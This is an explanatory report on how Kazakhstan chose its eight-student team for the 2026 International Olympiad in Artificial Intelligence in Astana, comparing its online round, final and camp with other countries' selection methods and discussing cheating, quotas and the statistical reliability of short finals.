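# Kazakhstan's selection of students for the 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence

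## The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence and its basic terms

In April 2026, Kazakhstan held AI Olymp, its national olympiad in artificial intelligence, to select school students for that summer's International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI). Kazakhstan hosted the IOAI in its capital, Astana, on 2–8 August and entered eight students. All eight won medals, according to DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall* (2026).

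The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) is a yearly contest for secondary school students, similar to the older international olympiads in mathematics and chemistry. Contestants write code, train machine-learning models and submit the results for scoring. According to the olympiad's regulations (IOAI, 2025), the LERAI Foundation, a Bulgarian non-profit, founded the contest in December 2023 and still manages its money. An International Board admits countries and chooses hosts, while an International Scientific Committee oversees the syllabus and tasks. Each country takes part through a national organisation. In Kazakhstan, this is the Competitive Programming Federation of Kazakhstan (CPFED), which selects and trains the team.

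### Who may enter

Every accredited country can send one team of up to four contestants, plus an adult team leader who does not compete. The Board decides each year whether to allow a second team, and in 2026 it did. Kazakhstan's eight students therefore made up two full teams, the most any country could bring.

IOAI's *Registration* page for 2026 lists an early fee of 1,550 euros for a first team and 3,000 euros for a second. For late entries, these rise to 2,600 and 3,700 euros. The fee covers accommodation, meals and local transport, but teams pay for their own flights, visas and insurance.

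Contestants in 2026 must be 20 or younger on 1 July. People usually give the age limit as "under 20", which was the 2025 rule. That year, contestants had to be younger than 20 on the first day of the individual competition (IOAI, 2025). A student who turned 20 in March 2026 met the 2026 age limit but would have been too old under the 2025 wording. For most candidates the school condition matters more. A contestant must have been in full-time primary or secondary education on or after 1 December of the previous year, so a student who finished school in the spring can still compete in August. Home-schooled students qualify if they were still working towards a diploma on that date.

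The olympiad also sets conditions for national selection. Each country must select its students through nationwide competitions open to all residents in education there. Nobody may run any stage for profit, although organisers can charge small fees to cover travel, lodging and the actual cost of the contests. The Board can withdraw a country's accreditation if it finds significant inconsistencies in how the country picked its team. Results in informatics, mathematics, linguistics or a related field count as well as results in AI, so a country with no AI olympiad of its own can still send a team.

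### The three contests

IOAI's *Contest Rules* for 2026 cover three competitions, and only one of them produces medals.

In the Individual Contest, each student works alone at a computer for two six-hour rounds. In Astana, these were held on 4 and 6 August. About a month before the contest, the organisers release at-home tasks, which are practice problems that do not count towards the result. Teammates do not affect a student's medal, so a "team" at the IOAI is mostly a group of individuals who travel together.

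The exception is the Team Challenge, where team members work together and compete for separate trophies. Its form changes from year to year. In 2024, teams used AI tools to design an album cover and a music video for a Bulgarian pop star. The 2026 challenge was about robots. All teams competed in a simulation on 3 August, and the ten best went on to work with real machines.

The third contest is GAITE (Global AI Talent Empowerment), a simplified version of the Individual Contest for countries with little olympiad history. Under the 2025 rules, its contestants could ask for hints, had easier problems on the second day and competed on a separate scoreboard for awards other than medals. A country can enter either the main competition or GAITE, but not both.

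### From Burgas to Astana

The first IOAI took place in Burgas, Bulgaria, in August 2024, with 41 teams from 32 countries and territories. Reports put attendance at around 200. *Bulgaria Wins One Gold, Two Bronze Medals in 1st International AI Olympiad*, from the Bulgarian news agency BTA, reports "over 200" participants in 40 teams. If teams had four members then, as they do now, 41 teams would have had 164 students, and the total would pass 200 only if it included team leaders.

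Kazakhstan took part in the 2024 olympiad in Burgas. It does not appear among the medal winners in IOAI's *2024 Results & awards*, but that list is hard to compare with later years because the 2024 medals went to whole teams, in a Scientific Round and a Practical Round.

Beijing hosted the second olympiad in August 2025, with 310 students from 63 countries and territories by the fullest count. *NTU-trained high schoolers win big at International Olympiad in AI* (2025), published by NTU Singapore, which trains Singapore's team, reports 284 contestants. The 2026 olympiad in Astana was much larger again, with 466 contestants from 108 countries and territories in the final figures.

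Some of that growth came with financial help. When registration closed, IOAI (2026) announced that 40 countries and territories would receive assistance, more than twice as many as the year before. The number of countries therefore partly reflects the organisers' budget and effort, and is a poor measure of how many strong contestants there were. Singapore will host the fourth edition in July 2027.

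### Why the 2026 totals disagree

Sources give at least five different figures for the size of the Astana olympiad. Reports from the opening put it at more than 500 students from 106 countries, as in The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026) and *Astana Hosts IOAI 2026* (2026) on the city government's site, Astana.kz.

The figure of 106 matches the number of registered countries in the slides for IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026), an online briefing for national organisers on 30 June. The count was 103 when registration closed and 108 by the end, so the opening reports seem to have used a month-old list.

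The figure of 500 looks like a round estimate made before anyone had counted the contestants. It appears with 103 countries in DKNews.kz's *500 Young AI Talents from 103 Countries Gather in Astana* (2026) and with 110 in an announcement by Astana Hub (2026), a local partner of the event. A real headcount would have changed with the number of countries. In *IOAI 2026*, Safin (2026) instead uses "around 500" for participants, mentors and jury members together, but that total is too low. IOAI listed more than 120 teams, each with a leader, so the 466 contestants and their leaders come to more than 586 people, not including jurors.

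Figures published after the event are closer together but still differ. The Philippine delegation's release, AlphaGalileo's *Philippines bags silver, bronze medals in int'l AI Olympiad debut*, gives 466 competitors from 108 countries and territories. *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Turkish state science agency TÜBİTAK, gives 473 students from 108 countries. The regulations define a contestant as a team member who took part on at least one day, so my guess is that the other seven may have registered but never competed.

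Medals come only from the Individual Contest, so results are best judged against its number of contestants, which is smaller than any of these totals. AI Singapore's *International Olympiad in AI* page lists 440 contestants from 95 countries and territories in that contest, with GAITE running alongside. The remaining 26 students and 13 countries were probably the GAITE entrants, although no organiser has published the split. The two Beijing totals also differ by 26, which may have the same cause. Using 440 changes percentages slightly. The Philippines' best student came 80th, which is in the top 18% of 440 contestants, compared with the 17% given in the release.

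### The move from Abu Dhabi

The 2026 olympiad moved to Astana from Abu Dhabi, where the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) had planned to host it and had already put considerable work into it. On 21 March 2026 Elena Marinova, who chairs the Board, told national organisers in a letter published by IOAI (2026) that IOAI and MBZUAI had jointly decided to relocate the event "following the recent developments in the Middle East". She called the decision a precaution for the safety of contestants.

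Marinova wrote that, in choosing a replacement, the organisers had considered safety, ease of travel, the local team's experience and readiness, government support, and whether the host could keep the planned dates. According to the letter, the US State Department had Kazakhstan at its lowest warning level, and people of most nationalities could get visas quickly online. The local team was CPFED, which had recently hosted the international chemistry and biology olympiads and the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students.

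The last criterion probably ruled out many candidates. There were 19 weeks between the letter and arrival day, very little time to find beds, a hall and several hundred identical workstations. Some arrangements ran late as a result. At the briefing on 30 June, less than five weeks before the teams arrived, the organisers still had no final hotel prices for guests with special room requests.

The move meant that one federation was now both choosing Kazakhstan's team and running the international contest, with the national final only weeks away. The regulations also have the host appoint its own scientific committee, which prepares and tests the tasks under the supervision of the international one. Any host country is in this position. A team leader may not have worked on that year's Scientific Committee or sit on the jury, but this partial safeguard does not obviously cover others who help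 train a team.

### The machine learning behind the tasks

The contest tasks are hard to understand without a few terms from machine learning. Suppose the rangers at a nature reserve have 1,000 photographs from automatic cameras in the mountains and want a program that picks out the ones showing a snow leopard.

The program they need is a *model*. It takes in a photograph as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and does arithmetic on them with a second set of numbers, the model's parameters, to produce a single value between 0 and 1. Any value above 0.5 counts as "leopard". Nobody writes rules about spots or tails into the model. The parameters start out close to random, so the first answers are useless.

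To improve them, the rangers label 800 of the photographs by hand as "leopard" or "no leopard". These are the *training data*. The computer runs a batch of them through the model, measures how far the answers are from the labels, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It then repeats this with the next batch. After thousands of such steps, the model gets most of the 800 right.

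That proves less than it seems to, because the model was trained on the answers. The model is therefore tested on the other 200 photographs, whose labels the rangers know but the model's builder never sees. These photographs are the *hidden test set*. An olympiad needs one for the same reason that a school does not hand out an exam with the answers filled in.

A *metric* is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score. Accuracy, the share of photographs the model gets right, is a bad metric here because a program can score well without finding any leopards. If 20 of the 200 test photographs show a leopard, a program that always answers "no leopard" is right on the other 180 and has 90% accuracy.

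Now take a trained model that finds 15 of the 20 leopards and raises five false alarms. Its accuracy is 95%, which hardly looks like progress over the program that does nothing. A metric called F1 separates them properly. It combines precision (the share of the model's "leopard" answers that are correct, here 15 out of 20) with recall (the share of real leopards that it finds, also 15 out of 20):

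F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The trained model scores 0.75. The program that always answers "no" scores zero because it finds no positive cases. IOAI tasks use accuracy, F1 and other metrics, and the metric for each task is given in its statement. A contestant who improves the wrong metric can work for six hours without raising their score.

The always-no program can serve as a *baseline*, a simple solution whose result marks the bottom of the scale. The IOAI organisers usually supply one with the task, and a student who only matches it earns no points. A raw score of 90% can therefore be excellent or worth nothing, depending on the baseline's score.

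The most common problem is *overfitting*. A model with enough parameters can more or less memorize its training photographs, including accidents such as a smudge on one camera's lens. It then scores 100% on the 800 photographs used for training. On the 200 new ones, it might find only six leopards and raise 14 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.3 and an accuracy of 86%, which is lower than the accuracy of a program that always answers "no leopard". Nobody could tell this model from a good one by its training score alone.

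Contestants can also overfit without noticing when they use the scoreboard to choose a model. Under the 2025 rules, students saw scores from a separate validation set during the round, but the test set determined the final result. Suppose a student submits 20 models, each of which would be right on 90% of photographs in the long run, with unrelated mistakes. If the validation set has 100 photographs, luck alone moves each score by about three points either way, and the best of the 20 will typically score around 95%. The student picks that model, and its score drops back to about 90% on the test set. One defence is to keep some of the labelled photographs out of training and use them only once, at the end, to check the chosen model.

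## How Kazakhstan chose its 2026 team

Kazakhstan chose its team through AI Olymp, which CPFED held for the second time in spring 2026. More than 500 students applied. After an online round, CPFED invited the best 40 to Astana for a two-day final in April. Twenty-three finalists won medals, and the top 12 became candidates for the national team. Eight students competed at the IOAI in August.

According to news reports in April, all 12 students would represent Kazakhstan, but the IOAI allows a country at most two four-person teams. The 12 were very probably a shortlist, as in 2025, when the top 12 went to a training camp and CPFED formed the team from that group.

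### From 500 applicants to 40 finalists

| Stage | Students | Share of the previous stage | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 500 | – | 100% |
| Reached the final in Astana | 40 | 8% | 8% |
| Went forward as candidates | 12 | 30% | 2.4% |
| Competed at the IOAI | 8 | 67% | 1.6% |

The online round eliminated about 460 students, the final eliminated 28, and the last cut eliminated four. One in five finalists made the team, as did two in three of the shortlisted candidates.

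These percentages use 500 for "more than 500", so the shares of all applicants are slightly too high. They also include everyone who applied, but some people who sign up for an online contest never log in. None of the reports gives the number who competed, but if 200 of the 500 had not taken part, the 40 finalists would have been 13% of those who did.

CPFED's registration site describes AI Olymp as an olympiad for grades 9–12 to find and support talented young people in AI, machine learning and data analysis. The entry gives the date as 6 April, without a year. It probably refers to the online round of the 2025 contest, because all the entries with full dates are from 2025 and that year's final was over by 6 May. The 2026 contest may well have been open to the same grades, but the reports do not mention which grades could enter.

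The same site lists another CPFED olympiad, in competitive programming, which also starts with an online round. It has two divisions, one for gymnasiums, lyceums, private schools and specialised schools, and one for ordinary city, district and rural schools. Forty students from each reach the final. The AI Olymp entry mentions no divisions, so students from village schools and specialised mathematics schools apparently compete for the same 40 places.

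### The final in Astana

In 2026, the finalists spent two days on what DKNews.kz calls "complex practical challenges". The 2025 final had lectures by AI specialists and two five-hour rounds, according to El.kz's *Astana hosts 1st ever Republican Olympiad on AI among schoolchildren* (2025). The IOAI itself has two six-hour rounds, so the formats are close. CPFED had little reason to change the 2025 format for 2026, but no report gives the length of that year's rounds.

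The two finals were otherwise nearly the same size:

| | AI Olymp 2025 | AI Olymp 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Not reported | More than 500 |
| Finalists | 40 | 40 |
| Format of the final | Two five-hour rounds | Two days, hours not reported |
| Medallists | Half of the finalists | 23 |
| Students taken forward | 12 | 12 |
| Students at the IOAI | 8 | 8 |

The 2026 final gave medals to 23 of the 40 finalists (57.5%), three more than in 2025. Astana Hub, the technology park that was general partner of the 2025 contest, said the organisers gave so many medals to encourage the students and raise interest in AI and programming.

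A medal therefore did not guarantee a place on the shortlist. If the 12 candidates were the 12 highest-placed medallists, the cutoff fell between 12th and 13th place, and another 11 students won medals in 2026 but went no further. An AI Olymp medal on a university application therefore means that the student got through the online round and finished in roughly the top half of the final, but not necessarily that they came close to making the national team.

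The original announcement of the April results, whether from CPFED, a ministry or the national news agency, has not been found. Later reports do not give the exact dates, the tasks, the scoring method, the split between gold, silver and bronze, or any student's score. CPFED may have posted some of this on social networks, where it promised to announce the date of its competitive programming final. Without the scores, outsiders cannot tell by how much the student in 13th place missed the shortlist.

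Without the number of applicants for 2025, it is unclear whether reaching the final became harder in 2026. Both years had 40 finalists. If 250 students applied in 2025, 16% of them reached the final, twice the share in 2026. If 500 applied, the share was the same in both years.

### Why 12 students became eight

The evidence is clearest for 2025. Before that year's team was chosen, Astana Hub wrote that the top 12 would attend special training camps, "culminating in the formation of Kazakhstan's national team". Eight students then went to Beijing. Korzhumbayev (2025) names all eight in *Kazakhstan ranks among the global leaders at the Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*. Seven won medals and one received an honourable mention. So AI Olymp produced 12 candidates in its first year, and CPFED dropped four of them during or after the camps.

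No report says that the camps decided the 2026 team, but several details are consistent with it. As before, there were 12 students at the start and eight at the end. DKNews.kz lists intensive training camps among the steps before the olympiad. It also quotes Danabek Kaliazhdarov, CPFED's secretary general, who speaks of the final in Astana in the past tense, then adds, "The result will be a national team". His use of the future tense suggests that the 12 were not yet the team.

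The mistake in the April reports is easy to make because "the top 12 go forward for the IOAI", which is true of a shortlist, is worded much like "the top 12 will compete at the IOAI".

How CPFED chose between the 12 is still unknown. It may have set new tests at the camp and either used those scores alone or added them to the April scores. It may also have taken the top eight from April and trained the other four as reserves. Some candidates could have withdrawn or failed to meet the IOAI's conditions on age and schooling. Under the 2025 arrangement, the camp came before the team was chosen, so further assessment is the most likely explanation, but no published rule confirms this.

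The difference matters a lot to the students. If the camp had its own tests, the candidate who came 12th in April could still overtake the one who came first, and so had a strong reason to work hard until the last day. If the April order stood, the bottom four were there to learn and could join the team only if someone ranked above them dropped out, for example because of illness.

A published April ranking would largely settle this. Eight students can be chosen from 12 in 495 ways, so if the final team matched April's top eight exactly, the camp probably had little influence on the choice. If two or three of the eight came from the bottom of the shortlist, either CPFED must have used something besides the April scores or several candidates dropped out.

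The date of the final selection is also uncertain, though at least half of the team seems to have been chosen by mid-July. Abu Kanabek, Islamnur Khusainov, Dauzhan Beketov and Sultanbi Isatai represented Kazakhstan from 14 to 19 July at EUROAI, a new regional olympiad in Romania, which they entered online. Korzhumbayev (2026), in *Kazakh Students Win Gold at European AI Olympiad*, calls them the national team and says their next competition is the IOAI. All four won medals at EUROAI and competed in Astana two weeks later.

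Nothing in the reports suggests that EUROAI served as a last test for the team, though it could have. To use it that way, CPFED would have needed to compare the four with the other candidates, who did not compete there. A decision after 19 July would also have been very late, because the IOAI organisers release the at-home tasks about a month before the contest.

The timing in 2025 was similar. ISSAI (2025), an AI research institute at Nazarbayev University in Astana, reported in July that three students from its summer programme had earned places on the team for the Beijing olympiad, which began on 2 August. In both years, at least some students had learned by about three weeks before the olympiad that they would compete.

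### The eight who competed

DKNews.kz gives the school and region of each member of the 2026 team. Four of them had also competed in Beijing:

| Student | School | Region or city | Result in Beijing, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dauzhan Beketov | Lyceum No. 165 | Almaty | Bronze |
| Sultanbi Isatai | Nazarbayev Intellectual School, Karaganda | Karaganda | Gold |
| Abu Kanabek | Republican Physics and Mathematics School | Almaty | Gold |
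| Alem Amenov | Bilim-Innovation Lyceum, Semey | Abai | – |
| Zhanibek Kassymkhan | Nazarbayev Intellectual School, Taldykorgan | Zhetysu | Gold |
| Ulugbek Usmanov | Nazarbayev Intellectual School, Taraz | Zhambyl | – |
| Islamnur Khusainov | Nazarbayev Intellectual School, Taraz | Zhambyl | – |
| Dinmukhammed Yntykbay | Nazarbayev Intellectual School, Taraz | Zhambyl | – |

Name spellings vary between reports. Isatai also appears as Isatay and Issatay, and Kassymkhan as Kasymkan, so matching names across the two teams by computer will undercount the returning students.

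All three of Kazakhstan's gold medallists from Beijing returned to the team in 2026. Of the other five members of the 2025 team, only Beketov returned. It is unclear from the reports whether the other four had finished school, failed to qualify, or decided not to enter again.

It is also unclear whether the returning students had to start again from the online round. DKNews.kz says the whole 2026 team was chosen through the online round and the final, which suggests that they did, but no list of finalists is available to confirm this. Some countries let past medallists skip the early stages, and if Kazakhstan did the same, not all 40 places in the final were open to the applicants.

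Either way, 1.6% overstates the average newcomer's chances. Four of the eight places went to students who had already been through the 2025 camps and an IOAI. That left four for everyone else, or about 0.8% of 500 applicants. Applicants were not equally strong, though, and a well-prepared newcomer's chances were much better than that.

DKNews.kz calls the preparation "year-long", but only about four months passed between the start of April and the opening of the olympiad on 2 August. A student who first came through AI Olymp that spring could have had a year of preparation only if it had begun before the selection did. The description may reflect the experience of the four returning students, who had been in Beijing about a year earlier, in August 2025.

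Five of the eight students attend Nazarbayev Intellectual Schools, a network of selective state schools, and three of them go to the same school in the southern city of Taraz. The other three students attend lyceums or a specialised school. Judging by the names of the schools, nobody on the team attends an ordinary comprehensive.

This does not show that the selection favoured such schools. To judge that, one would need to know how many of the 500 applicants attended them. A team made up entirely of students from selective schools would be stronger evidence of an advantage if 10% of applicants attended those schools than if 60% did. CPFED presumably has this information from the registration forms, and it would be more useful to other organisers than the list of winners.

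The team was less concentrated by region. Its members came from the city of Almaty and four regions, and six of the eight lived outside Almaty. None came from Astana, the host city. The online first round probably helps, since a student in Semey or Taldykorgan can enter without paying to travel across the country, and only the 40 finalists had to travel.

### Who ran the selection

According to Korzhumbayev, CPFED handled the team's selection, training, logistics and coordination in 2025. DKNews.kz reports that CPFED led the preparation again in 2026, with support from two ministries, one responsible for education and the other for AI and digital development. The reports do not describe that support or credit either ministry with setting tasks or choosing students.

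The federation's background is in programming contests. El.kz's *Federation of Competitive Programming* describes the federation as an attempt to turn Kazakhstan's scattered successes in these contests into an organised system, with the ICPC world finals as the main benchmark. Kazakhstan had been entering the ICPC for more than 20 years. This gave CPFED experience with online rounds, finals and training camps, but programming contests test algorithms, and a good machine learning task requires different expertise.

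In 2025, CPFED organised the first AI Olymp jointly with DSML.KZ, a community of specialists in data science and machine learning, Astana Hub reported at the time. DSML.KZ probably helped to write or check the tasks, although the announcement does not describe how the work was divided. The accounts of the 2026 selection do not mention the group, but it may still have been involved, since those accounts are short and mostly about the international olympiad.

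The Ministry of Digital Development, Innovations and Aerospace Industry, then led by Zhaslan Madiyev, backed the first AI Olymp. Madiyev still backed the contest in 2026, by then as a deputy prime minister and head of the new Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development.

In 2025, Astana Hub was general partner of both AI Olymp and the team that went to Beijing. In 2026, it described itself as a local partner of the IOAI, a role in hosting the international contest. It is unclear from the reports whether Astana Hub also backed the 2026 national selection.

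Kaspi.kz, a Kazakh company that runs a payments and online shopping platform, appears to have taken over part of that work. It was the general partner of IOAI 2026, and an article in the newspaper *Vremya* (2026) says it cooperates with CPFED and helps prepare the national team. The article reads like sponsored material because much of it is about the company's products and chief executive, and it does not say how much Kaspi.kz spent or on what.

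CPFED and its partners decided to pay 6.5 million tenge (about $14,000) for each gold medal at the IOAI, 4.3 million for a silver and 2.2 million for a bronze, with money from Kaspi.kz and Freedom Holding Corp., a financial group. The eight students won two golds, two silvers and four bronzes, so they were due 30.4 million tenge, or about $65,000. The four candidates who missed the team could not earn a bonus. The team's mentors were to receive 2 million tenge each for preparing medallists. This gives anyone who both trains the candidates and helps choose the team a direct financial interest in picking the students most likely to win a medal that summer over younger ones who might do better a year later.

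## Choices in designing a national selection and how it can go wrong

An online round, a final and a camp are only one way to pick a team. Under the 2025 registration rules, IOAI let each country's coordinator choose the method, provided the selection was fair and the contestants were among the best in the country. Organisers have used that freedom in very different ways:

| Selection | First round | Students left after each later cut |
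|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 2026 | Online round, more than 500 applicants | 40, 12, 8 |
| Japan | Ten-day data competition | Top 10%, 8, 4 |
| Hong Kong, 2026 | Open round, more than 800 entrants | 25, 12, 8 |
| Singapore, 2026 | 300 multiple-choice questions in school computer rooms | 150, about 60, 10, 8 |
| Taiwan, 2026 | Written test without computers | 16, 8 |
| Poland, 2026 | Remote tasks | 138, then a national final |
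| Russia, 2026 | Online qualification | 60, 8 |

The starting figures are not strictly comparable. For Hong Kong, *Celebrating Our Students' Achievements at the 2026 IOAI*, from QES, a school with two students on the team, gives more than 1,200 participants at the start and 800 in the open round.

Some countries hold no AI contest. According to IOAI's *Countries & territories*, Bulgaria and Malaysia choose from students in their mathematics, informatics and linguistics selections, Egypt uses its informatics selection, and the Isle of Man picks from its linguistics olympiad. This costs almost nothing and starts from students who can already work under exam conditions. But it misses students who have spent years training models and have no interest in number theory, and the students it finds may never have trained a model. Norway combines the two approaches by using two rounds of its informatics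 olympiad as its first two rounds, then holding AI rounds. The first round had 1,180 participants.

### Open entry, nomination or invitation

In Portugal and Singapore, students enter through their schools. Portuguese teachers register whole classes, according to ONIA's *Official Regulation*. In Singapore, each school appoints a teacher to handle entries, and the organiser turns away most students who contact it directly. AI Singapore's *National Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* lists 33 participating schools and polytechnics for 2026.

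When students enter through a school, it can supply the room, the computers and a supervisor, and students are probably more likely to turn up if a teacher has entered them. But a student's chance to compete then depends on a teacher reading the announcement and acting on it.

Some organisers also limit how many students a school can send. Hong Kong's informatics olympiad, HKOI (2026), accepts up to 16 nominations per school, first come, first served, so a specialised school with 30 strong programmers must leave out 14 before anyone has tested them. Singapore applies its limit later, by setting school quotas for the 150 seats in the national final. AI Singapore says the quotas prevent over-representation of any one school but does not publish them, so students who miss the final cannot check whether their score or the quota kept them out.

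School quotas can exclude strong students in a country where talent is concentrated. Three of Kazakhstan's eight medallists in 2026 came from one school in Taraz, and a limit of two finalists per school would have kept one of them out, though the student who took that place might also have won a medal. Publishing the quota in advance would at least let schools plan for it.

Russia invites students based on their results in other contests. The criteria for its IOAI team, Central University's *Критерии отбора команд для участия в Международной олимпиаде по искусственному интеллекту (IOAI)*, list 14 contests in which a good enough result earns an invitation. Invited students take an online qualification, and the best go on to a camp.

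One of the 14 appears to be the Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, whose organisers reported 72,316 registrations for its training round in one season. Most of those people had signed up to practise for a different contest, and many strong candidates could reach the team selection by another route, so comparing this figure with Kazakhstan's 500 doesn't show which team was harder to get into.

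### Theory questions or model building

Taiwan chooses its camp participants with a written test. National Central University (國立中央大學) organises the selection and issued the rules, *2026 國際人工智慧奧林匹亞競賽（IOAI 2026）台灣國內初選選拔賽 競賽簡章* (2026). Candidates had three hours on 30 May to answer questions on machine learning, data handling and algorithms. They read pseudo-code and program fragments but wrote no working programs. An independent committee of academics set the questions and fixed the answers and marking scheme before the test.

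Singapore's 2026 preliminary round had 300 multiple-choice questions in three hours, or 36 seconds each. The 2027 round will have 150 questions in an hour and a half, according to AI Singapore's *About NOAI and the IOAI Pathway*. The shorter round will be less tiring, but students will still have only 36 seconds per question.

Theory tests are cheap to run because they need no graphics processors and a computer can mark multiple-choice answers in seconds. All candidates also work with the same equipment. But these tests measure different skills from the IOAI, since a student who can define overfitting in 36 seconds may still fail to notice it in their own model after five hours of work.

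A first round that tests theory is less of a problem if later rounds test coding. AI Singapore describes its preliminary round as a filter and does not claim that it resembles the IOAI. The 150 students who pass it face three programming problems and 20 more multiple-choice questions in the final. About 60 of them then take a further selection test with coding tasks. A student who builds models well but has gaps in theory has a fair chance of passing the first round and can make up for those gaps later. In Taiwan, the written test alone decides who gets one of the 16 camp places, so the same student may be eliminated before doing any coding.

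Marking rules can also distort a theory test. Singapore does not deduct marks for wrong answers. Assuming each question has four options, a student who knows 100 answers and guesses the other 200 will score about 150, while an equally knowledgeable student who leaves those 200 blank will score 100. The organiser rightly tells students to attempt as many questions as they can, but it should also explicitly tell them to guess.

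Japan begins with a ten-day data competition. This is much closer to real machine learning work, where most of the effort goes into trying ideas that fail. But it favours students with free evenings, a fast computer and a knowledgeable parent, and organisers cannot supervise contestants for the whole ten days.

A supervised practical final avoids most of these problems but can require a lot of equipment. China's 2025 final brought together more than 160 contestants on the same platform and in the same format as that year's IOAI, according to IOAI's *NOAI China Finals 2025* (2025). The organisers treated it as a rehearsal for the Beijing olympiad two months later. Few countries have enough equipment for a final of that size, though a smaller one needs less.

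### Copying and AI help in online rounds

An online round lets hundreds or thousands of students enter without travelling, but the organiser cannot see who is doing the work. In the qualifying round of the Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, which had 52,260 registrations, the organisers disqualified 977 students after plagiarism checks. That is 1.9% of registrations, and a larger share of those who submitted work.

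Besides the chance of a trip abroad, winners there receive benefits when they apply to Russian universities, according to HSE University, which helps run the contest. Organisers should expect more cheating when a result carries such a reward.

A plagiarism check normally compares every pair of programs and flags those whose structure is suspiciously alike, even when the variable names differ. People then review the flagged pairs, because two honest students who started from the same public tutorial can hand in very similar code. The method is good at finding students who copied from each other, but much worse at finding a student who got a fresh solution from an AI system, since there may be no matching program. The 977 disqualifications are therefore a poor measure of how many contestants had help from AI.

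Most organisers start by banning AI tools. The *Qualification contest rules* of the Open Olympiad, another Russian contest, forbid language models and any other tool that generates solution code. Contestants may not use material that appeared online after the round began, and they must take reasonable care to keep others from getting their solutions. Olimpiada Informatyczna's *XXXIII OI, zawody I stopnia, tura szkolna* (2025) is stricter for the school round of Poland's informatics olympiad, where contestants may open only the contest's own sites and the documentation for the programming languages. A supervisor can recognise a breach at a glance because so few sites are permitted. Both sets of rules depend mostly on contestants' honesty when there is no supervisor.

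Singapore requires supervision from the first round, which students take in school computer rooms. AI Singapore cites this supervision, the time pressure and the later final as safeguards against cheating with generative AI. Supervision and the final are much better safeguards than time pressure, because a short time limit mainly hinders people who look things up by hand and also penalises honest students who think slowly. One weakness is that schools supervise their own students while competing for seats in the final. Swapping supervisors between neighbouring schools would fix this with little effort.

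Poland's AI olympiad holds a supervised stage between the remote round and the national final. In March 2026, 138 students worked from 9 am to 4 pm on two consecutive days at universities in Kraków, Poznań, Warsaw and Wrocław, according to the University of Wrocław's *3rd Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*. Anyone who had relied on outside help at home had to work without it, and using four cities spared most students a trip across the country.

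A supervised final protects the team much better than it protects the other applicants. If five of 40 finalists had cheated in the online round (nothing suggests that this happened in Kazakhstan), they would probably finish near the bottom of a supervised final, and the team would be no weaker. But the five honest students in places 41 to 45 would have missed the final because of them, and its results could not correct that.

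The organiser can reduce this damage by checking provisional finalists' work before sending invitations. If 40 students each explained their own program in a ten-minute call, the calls would take less than seven hours in total. In Russia's team selection, coaches can set an extra exam if they doubt that a student's results are honest. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's *JAPAN AI CUP 中高生予測部門 募集要項（第２報）* (2026) describes a related Japanese school contest that judges source code as well as the accuracy of predictions. Its finalists then present their methods, normally in person.

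The organiser should not disqualify a student on suspicion alone. A student may write unusual code because a teacher taught them to, so the organiser should show the student the evidence and hear their explanation before deciding.

### How much luck a two-day final leaves

Even without cheating, a student who deserves a place can miss the team. Suppose 40 finalists compete on two days, and their scores on the two days correlate at 0.6, a figure assumed for this example and not measured at AI Olymp or any other olympiad. A correlation of 1 would mean that the second day's scores exactly repeated the pattern of the first, and 0 would mean that the two days' scores were unrelated.

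Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between students, as opposed to luck on the day. For the sum of two equally good rounds, the standard formula gives:

reliability = 2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75

A quarter of the variation in the totals therefore comes from luck, such as getting a task on a familiar topic, sleeping badly the night before, or taking two hours to find a bug.

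If the totals are scaled so that their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are, is 10 points, the luck in each student's total has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gap between eighth and ninth place will typically be much smaller, about 0.9 points. The student in ninth place then has a 46% chance of really being stronger than the student in eighth, so choosing between them by score is close to a coin toss. The ninth student has only about a 5% chance of really being stronger than the winner, so the final is far better at finding the best student than at deciding who gets the last place.

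A camp lets the organiser put off that decision. The more students go to the camp, the less likely it is that a better candidate has already gone home:

| Students taken to the camp | First student left out | Chance that this student is really stronger than the one in eighth place |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (no further selection) | 9th | 46% |
| 10 | 11th | 38% |
| 12 | 13th | 31% |
| 16 | 17th | 21% |

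Singapore took ten students to its week-long camp in June 2026, only two more than the eight it then chose, according to NTU's *Preparing Singapore's IOAI Team* (2026). Hong Kong and Kazakhstan shortlisted 12, and Taiwan shortlisted 16. The percentages apply only to the imaginary 40-student final, but the pattern would be similar elsewhere.

More tests at the camp also add evidence, though each extra pair of rounds helps less than the one before. If all rounds are of the same quality, the reliability of the total score is 0.75 after two rounds, 0.86 after four and 0.90 after six. If two students' real abilities differ by half a standard deviation, the stronger one finishes ahead 73% of the time after two rounds, 81% after four and 86% after six.

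These gains depend on adding the camp scores to the earlier ones. If an organiser discards the results of the final and picks the team on two camp rounds alone, the figure falls back to 0.75, despite the expense of the camp. The one decent argument for starting afresh is that students learn at different speeds, so the latest scores may better predict performance in August. Giving the camp scores more weight would account for this while still using the earlier results.

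Russia tests its candidates for longer than most countries do. Its 2026 camp had 60 students from 23 cities, 12 problems and more than 30 hours of competition, according to AI Alliance's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad (IOAI 2026)* (2026). If those hours were equivalent to five six-hour rounds of the quality assumed here, the reliability would be 0.88.

Poland has chosen its teams without a selection camp after the final. Its eight contestants in 2025 qualified through their results in the national final, according to the University of Warsaw, and one of them came first in the individual contest in Beijing. The first Polish edition, in 2023/24, included a camp, but it seems to have taken place before the team was decided. The organiser, Olimpiada AI, gave 30 finalists a week of lectures and workshops and chose two teams of four in the final. I like this order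 because all 30 get the teaching, even those who don't make the team, and the final decides the places.

The case for a single final is stronger than it appears from the 46% figure. If two students are so close that chance decides between them, sending the wrong one hurts the team very little, but the student left at home loses much more. A camp is therefore partly a way to build a better team and partly a way to be fair to students near the cutoff.

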